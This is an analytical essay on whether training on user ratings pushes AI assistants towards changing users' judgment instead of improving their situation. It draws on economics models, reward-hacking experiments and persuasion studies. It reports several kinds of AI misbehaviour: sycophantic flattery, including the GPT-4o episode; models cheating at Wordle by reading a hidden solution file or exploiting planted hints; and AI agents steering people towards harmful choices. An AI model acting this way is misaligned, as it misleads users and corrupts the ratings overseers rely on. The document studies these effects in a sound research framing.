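# Is it cheaper for an AI assistant to change a user's judgment than to improve the user's situation?

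## The argument and its premises

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn partly from ratings. People mark an answer as good or bad, or pick the better of two, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones rated well. An assistant can earn a better rating by improving the user's situation or by getting the user to think better of it. Some people in AI safety have argued since at least 2019 that changing the user's judgment usually takes a capable assistant less effort, and that training on ratings will therefore drift towards it.

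Take a tenant whose landlord has kept a deposit of $1,200 and cites a stained carpet. The tenant asks an assistant for help. The assistant could read the lease, look up the landlord's legal deadline for itemising deductions, draft a demand letter and, if the landlord ignores the letter, walk the tenant through a small claim. If all of that works, $1,200 comes back. Or the assistant could explain that carpets are expensive, that landlords deduct for stains all the time, and that a fight over the money would mean weeks of worry. A tenant who finds this convincing closes the chat feeling better and may well press the thumbs-up button, while the landlord keeps the money. (The advice might even be right, if the tenant really did ruin the carpet.)

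The *situation* is the facts about the user that the assistance should improve, in this case who holds the $1,200. The *judgment* is the user's assessment, accurate or not, of how good the outcome is. The assistant can raise the user's rating by recovering the deposit (the *improvement route*) or by persuading the tenant that the loss was reasonable (the *judgment route*). The judgment route leaves the situation unchanged.

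### What a rating records

The standard way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) describe its usual form in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Crowd-workers see several answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a *preference model*, to score any answer by how much people would like it. They then use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to give answers that the preference model scores highly.

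Users also rate answers directly with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company rates a model's trial answers using a mixture of signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and then updates the model to make higher-rated answers more likely.

An *immediate rating* records what someone thought of an answer, so it reflects the user's situation only as far as that person's judgment does. When a tenant asks for help getting a deposit back from a landlord, a crowd-worker may read the conversation and decide which reply seems better, or the tenant may press thumbs-up at the end of the chat, before posting the letter. Neither rating depends on whether the tenant gets the deposit back. It also matters who gives the rating. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia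 (2026) conjecture that training makes models more agreeable when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as the tenant does here, because that person will tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs.

### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Developers reward the assistant for high ratings.
2. Both routes raise ratings.
3. For a capable assistant, the judgment route costs less per rating point than the improvement route.
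4. Optimisation for ratings favours whichever route costs less.
5. Therefore ratings rise faster than situations improve.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim about what companies do, and its truth is a matter of degree. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, reports that developers now also train on synthetic data they generate from written specifications of how a model should behave, though human feedback remains central. The smaller the share of the reward that comes from ratings, the weaker the conclusion.

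Premise 2 is partly conceptual, because if a rating reports a judgment, whatever changes the judgment changes the rating. It also makes the empirical claims that assistants' answers do this in practice and that raters notice real quality. In their 2023 paper, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset of human preferences, had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, and fitted a regression to see which features predicted the raters' choices. Other things equal, raters preferred truthful answers. They also preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs and biases, and this was among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the probability that a rater preferred an answer by more than about 6%. Improving the user's situation and changing the user's judgment therefore both seem to raise ratings, though truthfulness in a text is only a proxy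 for an improved situation.

Premise 3 is entirely empirical, and the argument depends mainly on it. The *cost ratio* quantifies it as the cost of gaining one rating point by changing the user's judgment, divided by the cost of gaining one by improving the user's situation. If the ratio is below 1, changing the user's judgment is cheaper. There is no reason to expect the same ratio for every kind of request.

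Premise 4 is nearly true by definition for an ideal optimiser, which by assumption takes the easiest way to a given score. For actual training, it is a claim about how well the process approximates that ideal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, makes the general claim that surface traits such as length or deferential formatting correlate with high scores and are easier to produce than better reasoning, so the optimiser makes them more likely.

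Rating points and dollars have no common scale, so "faster" in the conclusion has to mean that ratings rise by more than the improvement in people's situations would have raised them alone. Those situations may still get better, but if the argument is right, the extra rise makes ratings a worse guide to how much good the assistant is doing.

### Three meanings of cost

People who make this argument tend to shift between three meanings of "cost", and the cost ratio can differ for each.

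Training produces some behaviours more easily than others. Reinforcement learning strengthens what the model already does some of the time, so a behaviour that appears in the first batch of trial answers has a long head start over one that almost never appears. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, the shift towards agreeing with users' mistakes shrinks to nothing if the model almost never agreed with them before this stage of training. Consolation is common in the text that models learn from, and presumably more common than a correct demand letter under the right state's tenancy law.

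*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers planted a hint in the prompt that let a model collect the reward without solving the problem. They then made the hint harder to use, for instance by replacing "12" with a sum that adds up to 12. The harder the hint was to use, the longer the model took in training to learn the shortcut. The researchers conclude that a model will take a shortcut when it is easier to find than the real solution.

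Cost can also mean the work an assistant does when it acts, including its reasoning, its searches and the length of its answer. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) varied this work in tests of models that had already been trained. Five models played the word-guessing game Wordle on a computer that also held a file with the solution. The file was hidden at six levels of difficulty, from plain view to encrypted and deep in a crowded directory tree, and each model played 30 times at each level. The rate of cheating fell steadily as the file became harder to reach. Two of the five models cheated in every run at the easiest level and in none at the harder levels.

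Both experiments support premise 4, since behaviour varied with how much effort the shortcut took. They have no bearing on premise 3, because the shortcut in each was a hint or a file and didn't require changing anyone's opinion. In the tenant's case, the difference in effort may be small anyway, since a good demand letter and a good consoling reply are each about a page long.

The last meaning of "cheaper" is needing less from the world in money, time, permission and other people's consent. Improving the tenant's situation may take a filing fee and a court date, and certainly takes a landlord who pays up, while changing the tenant's judgment takes ten minutes of their attention. These requirements influence training only if they affect the ratings, for example when tenants whose landlords refused come back and mark the advice down. If every rating arrives before the landlord has answered,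 a letter with no chance of working can score the same as one that succeeds.

So the three can differ for the same task. Fixing a user's broken program takes mostly effort from the assistant and almost nothing from the rest of the world, while the deposit case is the reverse. The fact that consolation needs nobody's consent shows that it requires little from the rest of the world, but not that training will lead the assistant to it first.

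### Christiano's pairs and Cotra's sycophant

The best-known early version of the argument is in *What failure looks like* (2019), a LessWrong post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The post contrasts goals that are easy to measure with goals that are hard to measure. Three of its five pairs are persuading someone versus helping them work out what is true (which Christiano credits to Wei Dai), improving their reported life satisfaction versus helping them live a good life, and reducing their feeling of uncertainty versus increasing their knowledge. The other two concern public and financial records: reported crimes versus actual crime, and wealth on paper versus real control over resources. These two cover more than changing a user's judgment, because police statistics can improve without anyone persuading a particular user of anything.

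The goals in each pair differ in whether trial and error can achieve them. In the post's example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many persuasion strategies and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants cannot do this, because no quick result separates good attempts from bad ones. They have to understand why their help should work. *What failure looks like* adds that machine learning will widen the gap between the two kinds of goal. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* doubts that this scenario is likely enough to worry about.

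How easy a result is to measure is separate from how much work it takes to produce. It is very easy to check whether the $1,200 deposit has reached the tenant's account, but recovering it may take a lot of work. A well-informed assistant can write an honest estimate of the tenant's chances in court in a few sentences, but the tenant would find it nearly impossible to grade. Christiano's contrast bears most directly on the first meaning of cost, because quick, visible results let training find a behaviour. It therefore supports premise 3 where the improvement is hard to observe, but not where it is easy to observe and merely laborious.

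Cotra's 2021 essay *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* supplied the word "sycophant", which researchers now use. Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, with no references and no trusted adviser. Some candidates are Saints, who want what is good for the child. Some are Sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or meets the letter of the instructions. Others are Schemers, who have plans of their own. The child can judge candidates only by their behavior in a work trial, and all three types can do well in a trial that an eight-year-old designs. The child represents the human who trains the model, the trial represents training, and a Sycophant represents a model that pursues human approval literally and single-mindedly. In one of Cotra's examples, a financial adviser model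 earns approval when its customers make money, and it learns to put them into Ponzi schemes because the returns look superb.

This essay also considers difficulty, in the sense of what is "easier" for the training algorithm to find. Cotra gives the example of a network that learns to recognise a made-up object from examples that are all red. Such networks usually learn the colour and ignore the shape, and once colour gives perfect accuracy, nothing in training pushes them to learn more. Cotra says that optimists and pessimists about alignment disagree about whether Saints or the other types are easier to find. The essay therefore treats the training version of premise 3 as an open question.

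*Sycophancy* has since come to mean, more narrowly, winning approval by agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. It is one form of the judgment route. An assistant that tells the tenant "you're right, your landlord is a crook" is sycophantic if the deduction was lawful. An assistant that talks the tenant out of a justified grievance also takes the judgment route, but it does so by contradicting the user. In both cases the landlord keeps the deposit. Researchers mostly measure agreement, so their results are only indirect evidence about the second kind of answer.

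### Why no intention to deceive is needed

The argument doesn't require an AI to have motives, as Cotra's candidates do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell worries that reinforcement learning changes the state of the world to get more reward, and that for a social media feed this state "is your brain". *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) examines this worry and finds that a system which picks posts to maximise clicks can have an incentive to shift its users' opinions if the posts influence those opinions and the changed opinions affect the system's score. An assistant that its own users rate automatically meets the second condition.

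Shapira and colleagues show how such an incentive can shape a model through training even if nothing in the system has a plan or an aim. In their idealised model of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If a model initially agrees with a user's mistake half the time and corrects it half the time, and agreeing answers score one point higher, training raises the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 73% when β is 1, and to 88% when β is 2. This happens because training makes high-scoring answers more common, and agreement is over-represented among them.

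By the same arithmetic, selecting for reward reduces sycophancy when corrections score higher. The researchers used publicly available reward models to score answers to factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or wrongly challenges a right one. Each question had 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Picking the best-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more frequent on those prompts as the number of candidates grew, and rarer on the rest. Selecting for reward therefore favoured the truth on most prompts, even though they invited agreement, at least on questions with a known answer.

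OpenAI accidentally produced a sycophantic model in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The few users who tried the model before release liked it, which helped persuade the company to launch it. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Because the company changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data alone.

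## How the cheaper route is chosen

The premise that optimisation favours the cheaper route doesn't settle how much cheaper that route must be, whether a small advantage attracts all of the effort or only most of it, or whether the developer can remove the advantage by scoring differently. Economists and computer scientists have studied these questions for people who are being graded, such as students, job applicants and teachers on performance pay.

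### Effort, features and scores

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) model an evaluator who wants an agent to put effort into one activity rather than another. Their main example is a teacher who wants a student to study rather than cheat. The teacher can see the student's marks but not how the student spends the week, so she has to reward the marks.

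The agent has a budget of *B* units of effort and divides it among *m* actions, with xⱼ units going into action *j*. The evaluator observes one or more *features*, such as a test mark or a homework mark. Each action feeds each feature at a conversion rate αⱼᵢ, which is the amount that one unit of effort on action *j* contributes to feature *i*. The contributions add up, and a function fᵢ turns the total into the value the evaluator sees:

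Fᵢ = fᵢ(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + … + αₘᵢxₘ)

The function always rises, but it may flatten, so the tenth hour of work can add less to a mark than the first. A scoring rule then turns the features into a final score. Kleinberg and Raghavan allow any *monotone* rule, meaning that doing better on every feature never lowers the score, and that the agent can always score higher by raising some feature. The agent cares only about the score, knows all the rates, and divides its budget to get the highest possible score.

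If the teacher could watch the student, she would reward studying. Keeping the grading scheme secret would not help for long, because students can work it out from their grades. Grades that no behaviour could affect would stop the cheating, but they would also remove the reason to study.

### Substitutability

Whether the evaluator can get the effort she wants depends on how cheaply the agent can replace it. Kleinberg and Raghavan call this *substitutability* and write it κ. Take one unit of the desired effort and note what it contributes to every feature. Then look for the smallest amount of effort, spread over the available actions in any way, that contributes at least as much to all of them. As a linear program, κⱼ is the smallest value of

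y₁ + y₂ + … + yₘ

such that α₁ᵢy₁ + α₂ᵢy₂ + … + αₘᵢyₘ ≥ αⱼᵢ for every feature *i*, with no *y* below zero. It can never exceed 1, because a unit of the desired effort always matches itself.

If κ is below 1, no monotone rule elicits any of the desired effort. An agent whose plan includes studying can replace each unit of it with the mixture that takes less effort. No feature falls, so the score doesn't fall either, and the agent can spend the leftover effort on raising the score further. So a plan that includes studying is never the best one.

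If κ equals 1, some linear rule (a weighted sum of the features) makes it optimal for the agent to put the whole budget into the desired action. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove this using linear-programming duality, where the proof that no substitute takes less effort also gives the weights. They extend both results to combinations of actions, and conclude that if an evaluator can't get what she wants with a weighted sum, no more complex monotone rule will work either.

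### One rating

Kleinberg and Raghavan wrote about students, job applicants and restaurants on review sites, and this section extends their model to an AI assistant. The assistant is the agent, the developer is the evaluator, and an immediate rating is the only feature. The assistant can spend *a* units of effort on changing the user's judgment and *s* units on improving the user's situation, where effort is the work it does when it acts. Suppose each unit of effort raises the rating by 3 if spent on judgment and by 2 if spent on the situation, the same numbers the classroom example uses for cheating and studying. The rating is then *f*(3*a* + 2*s*).

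One unit of effort on improvement contributes 2, and so does two thirds of a unit on judgment, so κ is 2/3 and no effort goes to improvement. If the assistant splits 12 units of effort evenly, judgment contributes 18 and improvement contributes 12, for a total of 30. Replacing the 6 units on improvement with 4 more on judgment would also give 30 and leave 2 units unused. Putting all 12 units into judgment contributes 36.

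The cost ratio is also 2/3, because a point takes a third of a unit by the judgment route and half a unit by the improvement route, and 1/3 divided by 1/2 is 2/3. With one rating and constant rates, κ equals the cost ratio whenever the ratio is below 1. When the ratio is above 1, κ stays at 1 and improvement takes fewer units per point.

For a single rating the theorem is close to obvious, since the agent puts all its effort where the rate is highest. Two of its consequences are less obvious. First, the size of the advantage doesn't matter. The agent would neglect the user's situation as completely with rates of 2.01 and 2 as with rates of 20 and 2. Second, the developer can do very little by rescoring. Doubling the weight on ratings, stretching the top of the scale or subtracting a standard allowance for flattery all leave higher ratings scoring above lower ones, so the assistant's best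 plan stays the same.

Users can't give more than the maximum number of stars, but this limit is part of *f*, which acts on the sum of the two contributions. It therefore slows both routes equally, and the assistant still reaches any given rating with less effort by changing the user's judgment.

*On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) considers a similar problem in lending. Loan applicants can look more creditworthy by changing how they spend across their credit cards, or become more creditworthy by taking a money-management course. If the course raises their credit score more per dollar, the bank can apply its true standard and applicants will improve to meet it. If the card trick raises it more, the bank can raise its cut-off by the amount the trick adds to a score. It then approves the right people, but loses the chance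 to encourage anyone to become a better borrower. Similarly, a developer who lowers every rating to correct for expected flattery gets more accurate averages but leaves the assistant unchanged.

Grading students on homework as well as a test can make studying a better choice than cheating, because studying raises both marks while each way of cheating raises only one. Similarly, asking users for a second, later rating might make improving their situation a better choice for an AI assistant than changing their judgment.

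### Diminishing returns

The all-or-nothing result depends on constant rates, under which the hundredth compliment has as much effect as the first. Real compliments presumably lose their effect with repetition. A worried tenant may be pleased by one reassuring sentence but annoyed by the tenth. Improvement also has diminishing returns, since the first fix to a broken program may get it running and later ones only tidy it.

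Suppose instead that the rating rises by 6√*a* + 4√*s*, and that *a* + *s* is fixed. Differentiating, a little more effort on judgment adds 3/√*a* points per unit, and a little more on improvement adds 2/√*s*. If one of these were larger, moving some effort towards it would raise the rating, so at the best split they are equal:

3/√*a* = 2/√*s*, so √*a*/√*s* = 3/2 and *a*/*s* = 9/4.

The assistant puts 9/13 of its effort into judgment, about 69%, and 4/13 into improvement, about 31%. A budget of 13 units gives round numbers:

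| Plan | Units on judgment | Units on improvement | Points from judgment | Points from improvement | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judgment | 13 | 0 | 21.6 | 0 | 21.6 |
| Best split | 9 | 4 | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Even split | 6.5 | 6.5 | 15.3 | 10.2 | 25.5 |
| All improvement | 0 | 13 | 0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |

Now even an assistant that cares only about the rating does some real work for the user. But the user gets only 8 points of improvement, when the whole budget would have produced 14.4. The even split scores only half a point less than the highest-scoring split, so a weak or noisy training process might not tell them apart, although the even split leaves the user noticeably better off.

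The example also shows why the choice of route depends on the marginal cost ratio rather than the average. Starting from zero effort, the assistant can earn 12 points with 4 units of effort on judgment or 9 on improvement, so the average cost ratio is 4/9. With that ratio, the constant-rate model would predict no improvement at all. But once the assistant has put 9 units into judgment and 4 into improvement, a little more effort earns one point per unit on either route, so the marginal cost ratio is 1. An experiment that compares a purely flattering answer with a purely useful one measures something like the average ratio. Predicting how further training will change an already polite assistant requires knowing how many points additional politeness would earn.

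This is consistent with Kleinberg and Raghavan. Separate curves amount to two features, how pleasing the answer is and how well it works, and the user adds them into one rating. Charm does not raise the second feature, so κ for improvement is 1. If a rule rewarded only how well the answer works, the whole budget would go to improvement. The developer cannot apply that rule because the user reports only the sum.

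### The size of the budget

The definition of κ doesn't include *B*, so whether some monotone rule could elicit improvement doesn't depend on how much effort the assistant has to spend. Letting the assistant think for longer therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself. At constant rates of 3 and 2, an assistant spends nothing on the user's situation whether it has 12 units or 12,000. In the square-root example, the split is 9 to 4 at every budget.

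If the curves have a different shape, though, what one *particular* rating elicits can depend on the budget. The curve √*s* is infinitely steep at zero, so it is always worth making at least a little improvement. Economists call this steepness the Inada condition. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, point out that without it an optimising system may abandon some aspects of quality entirely. Suppose an extra unit of judgment is worth 6/(1 + *a*) points and an extra unit of improvement 2/(1 + *s*). The return on judgment starts at 6 and doesn't fall to 2, the starting return on improvement, until the assistant has put 2 units into judgment. Any budget up to 2 units therefore goes wholly to judgment, while a budget of 6 puts 5 units into judgment and 1 into improvement.

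Many real tasks also yield nothing until they are finished. Half a demand letter, for example, recovers none of the tenant's deposit. We can add this to the square-root curves by letting improvement count for nothing until the assistant has put 12 units into it. A larger budget then does bring improvement into the best plan. With a budget of 13, the best plan that includes improvement gains 19.9 points, less than the 21.6 from judgment alone. With a budget of 26, a plan with 12 units of improvement gains 36.3, more than the 30.6 from judgment alone. Kleinberg and Raghavan's assumptions exclude this case because they allow returns to flatten but not to jump.

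### Teachers, builders and muted rewards

These models build on economic work published nearly thirty years earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage when they could pay for results. They argued that most jobs contain several tasks, and employers can measure some of them much better than others.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression in favour of whatever the test covered. The two economists also mention a case of cheating, in which a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test in order to improve her own performance rating.

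When a worker in the model splits effort between two rewarded tasks, an extra hour earns the same on each. This condition gave the 9 to 4 split. If both tasks draw on the same pool of effort and the employer cannot measure one of them, an hour on the unmeasured task earns nothing, so any bonus for the measured task pulls all the effort towards it. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder remodelling a house. The owner can check whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, without which the job is worth nothing to the owner. The best contract pays a flat sum with no bonus for speed, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

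To get this result, Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly add the assumption that people are willing, up to a point, to work without a bonus and to divide their time as the employer asks. Without that willingness, people would do no work for a flat wage.

A rated assistant differs from the builder in that improving the user's situation and changing the user's judgment both affect the same measure. The 1991 model also covers this case, since it includes activities that affect the performance measure but that the employer doesn't want, such as manipulating accounting figures. When manipulation wastes resources, the best incentive balances that waste against the genuine work the incentive encourages, so it may be weaker than it would be without manipulation.

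An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by paying less for whatever competes with it. Similarly, a developer can give ratings a smaller share of the total reward, but this helps only if something else keeps the assistant useful. Wang and Huang include that something else when they adapt the 1991 model to AI training. In their equations, a share λ of the system's behaviour follows the evaluation and the remaining 1 − λ follows what the developer really wants. They prove that the system puts no more effort than the developer would choose, and generally less, into aspects of quality that the evaluation misses. They illustrate over-investment with sycophancy, where raters who cannot easily tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one give satisfaction too much weight. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they leave experiments to future work.

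In a similar mixture for the constant-rate example, a share λ of the reward comes from ratings, and the rest gives 2 points per unit of real improvement and nothing for a changed judgment. A unit of judgment then earns 3λ, while a unit of improvement earns 2λ + 2(1 − λ) = 2. The judgment route earns more only if ratings make up more than two thirds of the reward. With the square-root curves, the share of effort going to judgment falls gradually, from 69% when ratings are the whole reward to 36% when they are half of it. OpenAI's explanation of its April 2025 update describes a similar shift in the opposite direction, in which new signals weakened the main one.

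### Training compared with an ideal agent

Kleinberg and Raghavan's agent knows every conversion rate and optimises perfectly, though they list the assumption of perfect optimisation as a limitation of their work. Training works without those rates, by trial and error. It doesn't need a description of the scoring rule either, so keeping the rule secret would hinder training even less than it would hinder students. But training is a local search, limited to what the model already produces.

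Under the exponential formula from Shapira and colleagues, a trained model can be far from the total neglect of improvement that κ predicts. The formula approaches that result only as the optimisation strength β grows without limit. If the model initially takes the judgment route in 10% of its answers, and those answers score one point higher than the rest, training raises their share to 23% when β is 1 and to 45% when β is 2. If the initial share is 0.1%, with the same difference in score, it is still below 1% when β is 2. At ordinary strengths, the starting frequency can matter more than the difference in score.

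Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh many mediocre ones, because the weighting is exponential. Shapira and colleagues show that training can then increase agreement with the user's mistakes even where agreeing answers score worse on average. Their formula assumes unlimited preference data and exact optimisation, so experiments on trained models are needed to show how closely real training follows it.

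Wang and Huang defend the comparison with an ideal agent by arguing, as economists usually do, that a system need only behave *as if* it were maximising something. They suggest testing this by varying the budget and the cost of each kind of effort, then checking whether the system's choices are consistent with any single objective. The test would be worth doing, but it would show only whether the system behaves like an optimiser, not whether the optimum it settles on is the best available.

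Another weak point is the model's budget, under which effort spent on one action is unavailable for another. An assistant fixing a program can often write working code and add a sentence praising the user's design. The praise then inflates the rating without displacing any of the work. The routes compete when length or computing time is limited. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that penalizing the agent for each unit of effort has the same effect as a budget, so a penalty on long answers would also make the routes compete. They also compete when they are incompatible, as in the deposit case, where an assistant cannot both talk the tenant out of the claim and help win it in the same answer.

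Xie, Tan and Zhang (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement*, object that Kleinberg and Raghavan treat both gaming and improvement as linear in effort and ignore the delay before improvement shows. In Xie, Tan and Zhang's model, people improve gradually and value a reward less the longer they must wait for it. In the deposit case, if the rating is immediate, the assistant's rate for improvement covers only how competent the letter looks.

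The rates also differ between users, whereas the original model has one agent with one set of rates. *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms* (Alon, Dobson and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to many agents. According to Ahmadi and colleagues' summary, each agent has its own conversion rates, and nonlinear scoring rules can then succeed where linear ones fail. An assistant's case is the reverse, because one system faces many users who respond differently to the same effort.

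Suppose every user gives an assistant 2 points for each unit of effort it spends improving their situation. For a unit spent changing their judgment, 40% of users give 3 points, and the other 60%, who know the subject, give only 1. Changing judgment then earns 1.8 points on average, so an assistant that treats everyone alike does better by improving situations, and even the persuadable users get real help. An assistant that can tell the groups apart earns more, 2.4 points on average, by working on the judgment of the 40% and the situations of the 60%. If the proportions are reversed, changing judgment earns 2.2 points on average. The assistant that treats everyone alike then neglects everyone's situation, while the one that can tell users apart still helps those who know the subject.

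## What it costs an assistant to change a judgment

The rates of 3 and 2 points per unit of effort were illustrations. Nobody seems to have measured the real ones for an assistant and its users. But researchers have measured how much a conversation with an AI system changes what people believe or choose, which is close to the first rate.

### Against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans before collecting data. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. Their partner, who argued for the position, was either an AI model or a person, and nobody told them which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT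 about something non-political. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes.

Some of the human persuaders were very good. The researchers ran a four-round knockout tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited back roughly the top tenth. They hired 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them choose the topics, and paid them for about eight hours of preparation. They also hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The best performers in each of these groups could win up to £1,000.

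| Persuader | Number | Shift towards the position, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Top performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI models | several | about 13 points |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group. The debaters' coaching consisted of practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

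The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely tracked how far people's views moved.

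The later claims added much less than the earlier ones. The slowed AI did about as well as the coached debaters, so its dozen claims came with nearly 10 points, or 0.8 of a point each. The unrestricted AI made 25 more claims and gained 4.2 more points, less than 0.2 of a point each. These rates are rough, because the restriction changed the AI's speed and length as well as its number of claims. But they fit the flattening curves of the square-root example better than they fit a constant rate, which suggests that an assistant's first few arguments each change a judgment much more than its thirtieth does.

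Accurate and inaccurate claims had a similar association with persuasion and were linked equally strongly to a feeling of having learned a lot. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought that partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). These are correlations based on automated fact-checking, and the researchers did not vary accuracy experimentally. If they hold up, they matter at least as much as the 13 points do for comparing the effort of changing a judgment with the effort of improving a situation. An assistant has to look up a true claim about the tenant's rights, but it can invent a false one. If users respond to both equally, looking up the true claim does not make the assistant more persuasive.

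The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. Participants also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, so the persuasion doesn't appear to have reduced their goodwill toward it.

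Moving someone 13 points therefore took the AI about 1,800 words and the other person about a quarter of an hour. This is little work for the assistant and requires little from the outside world. The experiments don't show how easily models would learn this behaviour in training, because the researchers instructed them to persuade and told them how.

### Steering people towards a worse choice

An assistant that gives someone many facts about a policy may leave them better informed. Two other experiments gave the AI a hidden goal and, in some cases, instructions to manipulate.

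Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two invented health supplements. About a third of them read cards that favoured one side. The rest had at least five exchanges with the model, which had secret instructions to favour one side. One version contained only this goal and a rule against deceiving anyone. The other required manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt.

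The researchers counted a belief as flipped if someone began on one side of the midpoint and ended on the side the cards or the model favoured. Their counts give the following shares among people who started on the opposite side:

| Topic | Read cards | Talked to AI with a goal | Talked to AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
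| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model changed people's behaviour less than their beliefs. In the finance task, participants could stake a small bonus on the investment plan they had chosen. About 52% of the card readers did so, compared with 60 to 62% of those who had talked to the model. In the policy task, the model got more people to sign a petition but had no clear effect on donations. In the health task, it had no clear effect on whether people asked to see an adviser or gave up part of the bonus for a trial of the supplement.

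The health cards, which imitated reviews from a focus group, were unusually convincing on their own, so the model was compared against a stronger baseline. Participants also found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in safeguards on medical topics made its conversation duller. The result therefore doesn't show that people guard their health more carefully than their savings.

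Open manipulation added little in the policy task. Manipulative tactics appeared in 30% of the model's replies when it was told to use them and in 9% when it was given only a goal, yet the two versions changed beliefs and behaviour about equally. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes. A pleasant, one-sided conversation therefore seems to be enough to change a user's judgment.

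The comparison group read cards, so some of the model's effect may have come from having a conversation. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) included a neutral AI agent for comparison in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Their 233 participants imagined either a purchase, such as a fitness tracker or weight-loss pills, or a personal difficulty, such as a quarrel with friends or a critical boss. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. Some participants talked to the neutral agent, some to an agent with a hidden aim of pushing a harmful option, and some to an agent that also had a list of psychological tactics.

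In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 28% of cases after talking to the neutral agent and in 61% after talking to the agent with the hidden aim. (The paper's abstract gives 36% and 62%.) In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 13% and 42%. Adding the psychological tactics barely changed these rates.

Sabour and colleagues also asked whether people had found the agent helpful, which comes nearer to a price in ratings:

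| Agent | Found it helpful, financial | Found it helpful, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| Hidden aim plus tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

An agent lost about 11 percentage points of approval when it steered people towards a bad purchase, but less than one when it steered them towards a low opinion of themselves or a bad way of handling a quarrel. More people also remarked on signs of an ulterior motive in the financial scenarios, especially when the agent used tactics. These percentages are imprecise because each group had only about 40 people, and the decisions were hypothetical. But the larger Gemini study had similar results. Telling the model to manipulate people barely changed its average helpfulness rating for policy and raised it slightly for finance and health.

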